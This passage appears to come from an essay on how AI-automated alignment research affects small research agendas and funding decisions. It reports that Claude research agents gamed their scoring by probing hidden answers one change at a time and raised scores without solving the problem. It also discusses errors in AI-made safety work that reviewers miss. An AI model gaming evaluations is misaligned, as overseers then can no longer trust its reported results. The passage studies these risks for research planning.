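The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another good idea failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out hidden answers by changing one submitted answer at a time and watching the score.

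*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later experiment on ten familiar failures, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five Claude agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and tested the best-scoring ones on problems the agents had never seen.

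For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents' use of Claude cost about $4 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid the people $150.

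These experiments show that AI can do useful alignment research when a score measures success. They are much weaker evidence that AI can do useful work on agendas such as natural abstractions, where researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

### What cheap labour does to a small agenda

An agenda that can't achieve much with three people might do far better if AI multiplied their work. The table uses Kitcher's threshold formula with the same assumed saturation size of 40 people, and counts one researcher working at seven times the usual speed as seven researchers.

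| Speed-up from AI | Three researchers count as | Share of the agenda's prospects reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.6% |
| 1.3 times | 3.9 | 2.7% |
| 3 times | 9 | 12.9% |
| 7 times | 21 | 54% |
| 10 times | 30 | 84% |

A 1.3-fold speed-up would leave the agenda far below critical mass, while a sevenfold speed-up would take it past the halfway point without any new recruits. So the dispute about how much AI helps researchers matters as much to small agendas as the dispute about deadlines.

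Extra labour can also make a field large enough to be worth dividing between approaches. In the example with diminishing returns, 20 researchers should all work on the stronger approach. If AI made them as productive as 100, about a third of their effort should go to the weaker one.

The case for a hedge is stronger still if AI mainly helps the large agendas. Suppose AI agents already do the work of 100 people on the stronger approach. One more person there would raise its chance of success by less than 0.02 percentage points, while the first person on the weaker approach would add about 0.5 points, some 30 times as much. Wen and colleagues make a similar argument without the arithmetic. They want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that people have time for vaguer and riskier ones. This works only if those people are willing to move and are good at the new problems.

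### What remains scarce

Computing power limits how many experiments the agents can run. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of about 10,000 AI researchers in which computing power is the only scarce resource. Writing a proposal takes them so little effort that one small call for proposals drew almost a hundred. At $22 an hour, the $300,000 assumed earlier for one human researcher would buy about 13,600 hours of an agent's work, so researchers working on a small agenda could afford a good deal of help. Those who need to run experiments on large models would still have to compete with AI companies for chips.

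Human judgement is harder to buy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem, from tasks where experts cannot reliably recognise a good answer. The second kind includes deciding what a test on today's models implies about a much more capable one, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

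Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes on such tasks to be harder to find when AI does the work. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those that people miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce more research than anyone can check. A safety assessment could therefore be convincing but wrong, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, now leads Resolution, which benefits if funders think theory still needs people. But the concern doesn't depend on his position, since the Claude agents already found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

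Their list of difficult tasks also includes choosing which directions to pursue. As AI does more of the research, they expect people to act like a funding body, steering the work and judging the results. Funders are already short of people who can do this.

Many alignment questions can't be checked automatically. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that rarely appears in tests. They chose problems with existing benchmarks, and name eliciting latent knowledge as a problem that is harder to supervise. Work on the learning-theoretic agenda can be partly checked automatically. AI could help a great deal with proving its theorems, because a computer can check a formal proof, but a proof can't show that the researchers chose the right definition of an aligned agent.

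AI labour could therefore repeat the selection Wentworth described among people. Agents make visible progress on measurable problems, so companies give them more of those problems. The gap between large and small agendas then grows, even though AI has made research cheaper for both.

### When AI researchers favour the same ideas

A thousand copies of one model may explore much less than a thousand people would. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into 11 families of methods. When agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few families, such as having a model learn from its own answers. Agents given different, deliberately vague directions kept exploring more widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

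Chen and colleagues saw the same narrowing. In work on sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach prominent in the existing literature. In work on power-seeking, 95 percent used another standard technique. But the agents that explored more widely weren't more successful. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, the winning method did much better than the usual one in an open-ended audit of power-seeking but worse in an audit of sycophancy. Agents converging on the same method does little harm when the literature already contains a good one, but an unsolved problem may need a method that the literature doesn't contain.

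*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses simulations to study when this kind of agreement harms a whole community. Each of 100 simulated scientists had a research strategy made of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on up to nine others, so a change that helped one scientist could hurt another. In every round, a scientist could copy a more successful colleague, try changing one choice within their own expertise, or ask an AI for advice about ten of the 20 choices. Scientists kept a change only if it improved their results. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared it with communities that had no AI.

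In one version, the AI told everyone to copy ten of the choices made by whoever was doing best. This reduced the diversity of strategies by 25 percent on average. Moderate use still helped when those ten choices were largely independent of the other ten, because good advice for one scientist was then good for all. When the two sets depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little or not at all, and frequent use did harm. Communities with broad expertise could lose the most, because they often improved quickly at first and then settled on a worse strategy than they would have found without AI.

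Choosing at random among the top tenth of scientists' strategies helped only when the halves were largely independent. Advice fitted to each scientist's other choices worked much better. It improved results under a wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity.

A new theory of alignment probably resembles the version of the simulation in which everything is connected, since its definitions, assumptions and methods have to fit together. Advice based on what works in the largest agenda could therefore mislead researchers on a small one. But the simulated scientists always knew immediately whether a change had helped, and the AI that gave tailored advice could predict the effect of each change perfectly. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that bad advice would harm real scientists more, because they may not discover the mistake until much later.

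Instructing AI systems to disagree may not solve the problem. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) had groups of five AI agents discuss a false claim, such as that eating only lemons can cure cancer. After four turns, the agents received a correct statement from an authoritative source. In some discussions, Arman also told the agents to find a flaw in the consensus whenever their answers became too similar. Arman ran 310 discussions under each condition with each of two models.

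| Condition | GPT-4o mini groups that accepted the correction | Gemini 2.5 Flash groups that accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Told to dissent when answers grew too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Told to dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Given permanent roles, such as sceptic | 35.8% | not tested |

GPT-4o mini did better with temporary dissent and worse with permanent roles. The Gemini agents' answers became more varied after the instruction, but their conclusions hardly changed. In a sample of responses given after the instruction, 94 percent of Gemini's defended the false claim with a new explanation, compared with 24 percent of GPT-4o mini's. A funder who saw five different arguments from the Gemini group might mistake them for five independent judgements.

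Both models are small and much older than the best systems of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current AI systems behave as researchers. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the groups, including groups of GPT-4o mini agents, had accepted the correction. Arman gave the agents the right answer, which nobody can do for an open question in alignment. The experiment still establishes that varied wording can hide a shared conclusion, and it offers a way to test for this with few resources.

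Asaria and colleagues instead try to build disagreement into how AI researchers are organised. Some of their AI researchers avoid approaches that others have taken, some extend promising work, and some earn computing power by trying to refute other groups' results without exchanging messages with them. When one group reported a more efficient way to train language models, an unconnected group rebuilt the experiment and found a larger benefit, while other groups disagreed. Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared this arrangement with an unorganised population given the same computing power. Their example is also research on making AI more capable, so well-organised AI researchers could bring the deadline closer.

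### Preparing agendas for AI researchers

Short deadlines and cheap AI labour make a good written record of an agenda more valuable. If nobody can finish an agenda in time, its researchers could spend a year writing up their results, the problems that remain and what would count as solving them. Two people working for a year would cost $600,000 at the assumed salary. Writing up the eighteen smallest agendas would have a one-time cost of about $11 million, compared with up to $47 million a year to keep them all going.

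The experiments suggest that a record should explain problems and tests in detail but leave AI researchers free to find their own solutions. In one test, Chen and colleagues removed the agents' survey of earlier research and the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they ran each version only once. But starting the agents from a human researcher's specific idea didn't improve their results, and Wen and colleagues found that a long list of ideas generated in advance did worse than broad directions. The record should also include failed attempts, since published papers usually omit them and the next researcher may repeat them.

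The tests need the most care, because the AIs doing the research will exploit any weakness in them. For a mathematical agenda, a test could be theorems stated so that a computer can check their proofs. For natural abstractions, it could be predictions about models that didn't exist when the researchers wrote the record. If no such test is possible, the funder could pay one or two of the original researchers a retainer to judge later results, since a written record can't replace their judgement.

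The funder should also test the record while its writers are still available. It could give AI agents and a human newcomer everything in it except one known result, then ask them to work out that result. If they can't, the writers can add what is missing.

A funder that pays for AI labour directly would have to divide it deliberately among agendas. Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems, because Asaria and colleagues cite evidence that even different families of models start with similar ideas. Wen and colleagues, who tested a single problem, got better results when they gave each agent a different direction than when they let the agents choose. A funder could try the same across agendas. It could also plant a known error in a group's starting assumptions, as Arman did, and trust the group's agreement less if the group defends the error after seeing the correction.
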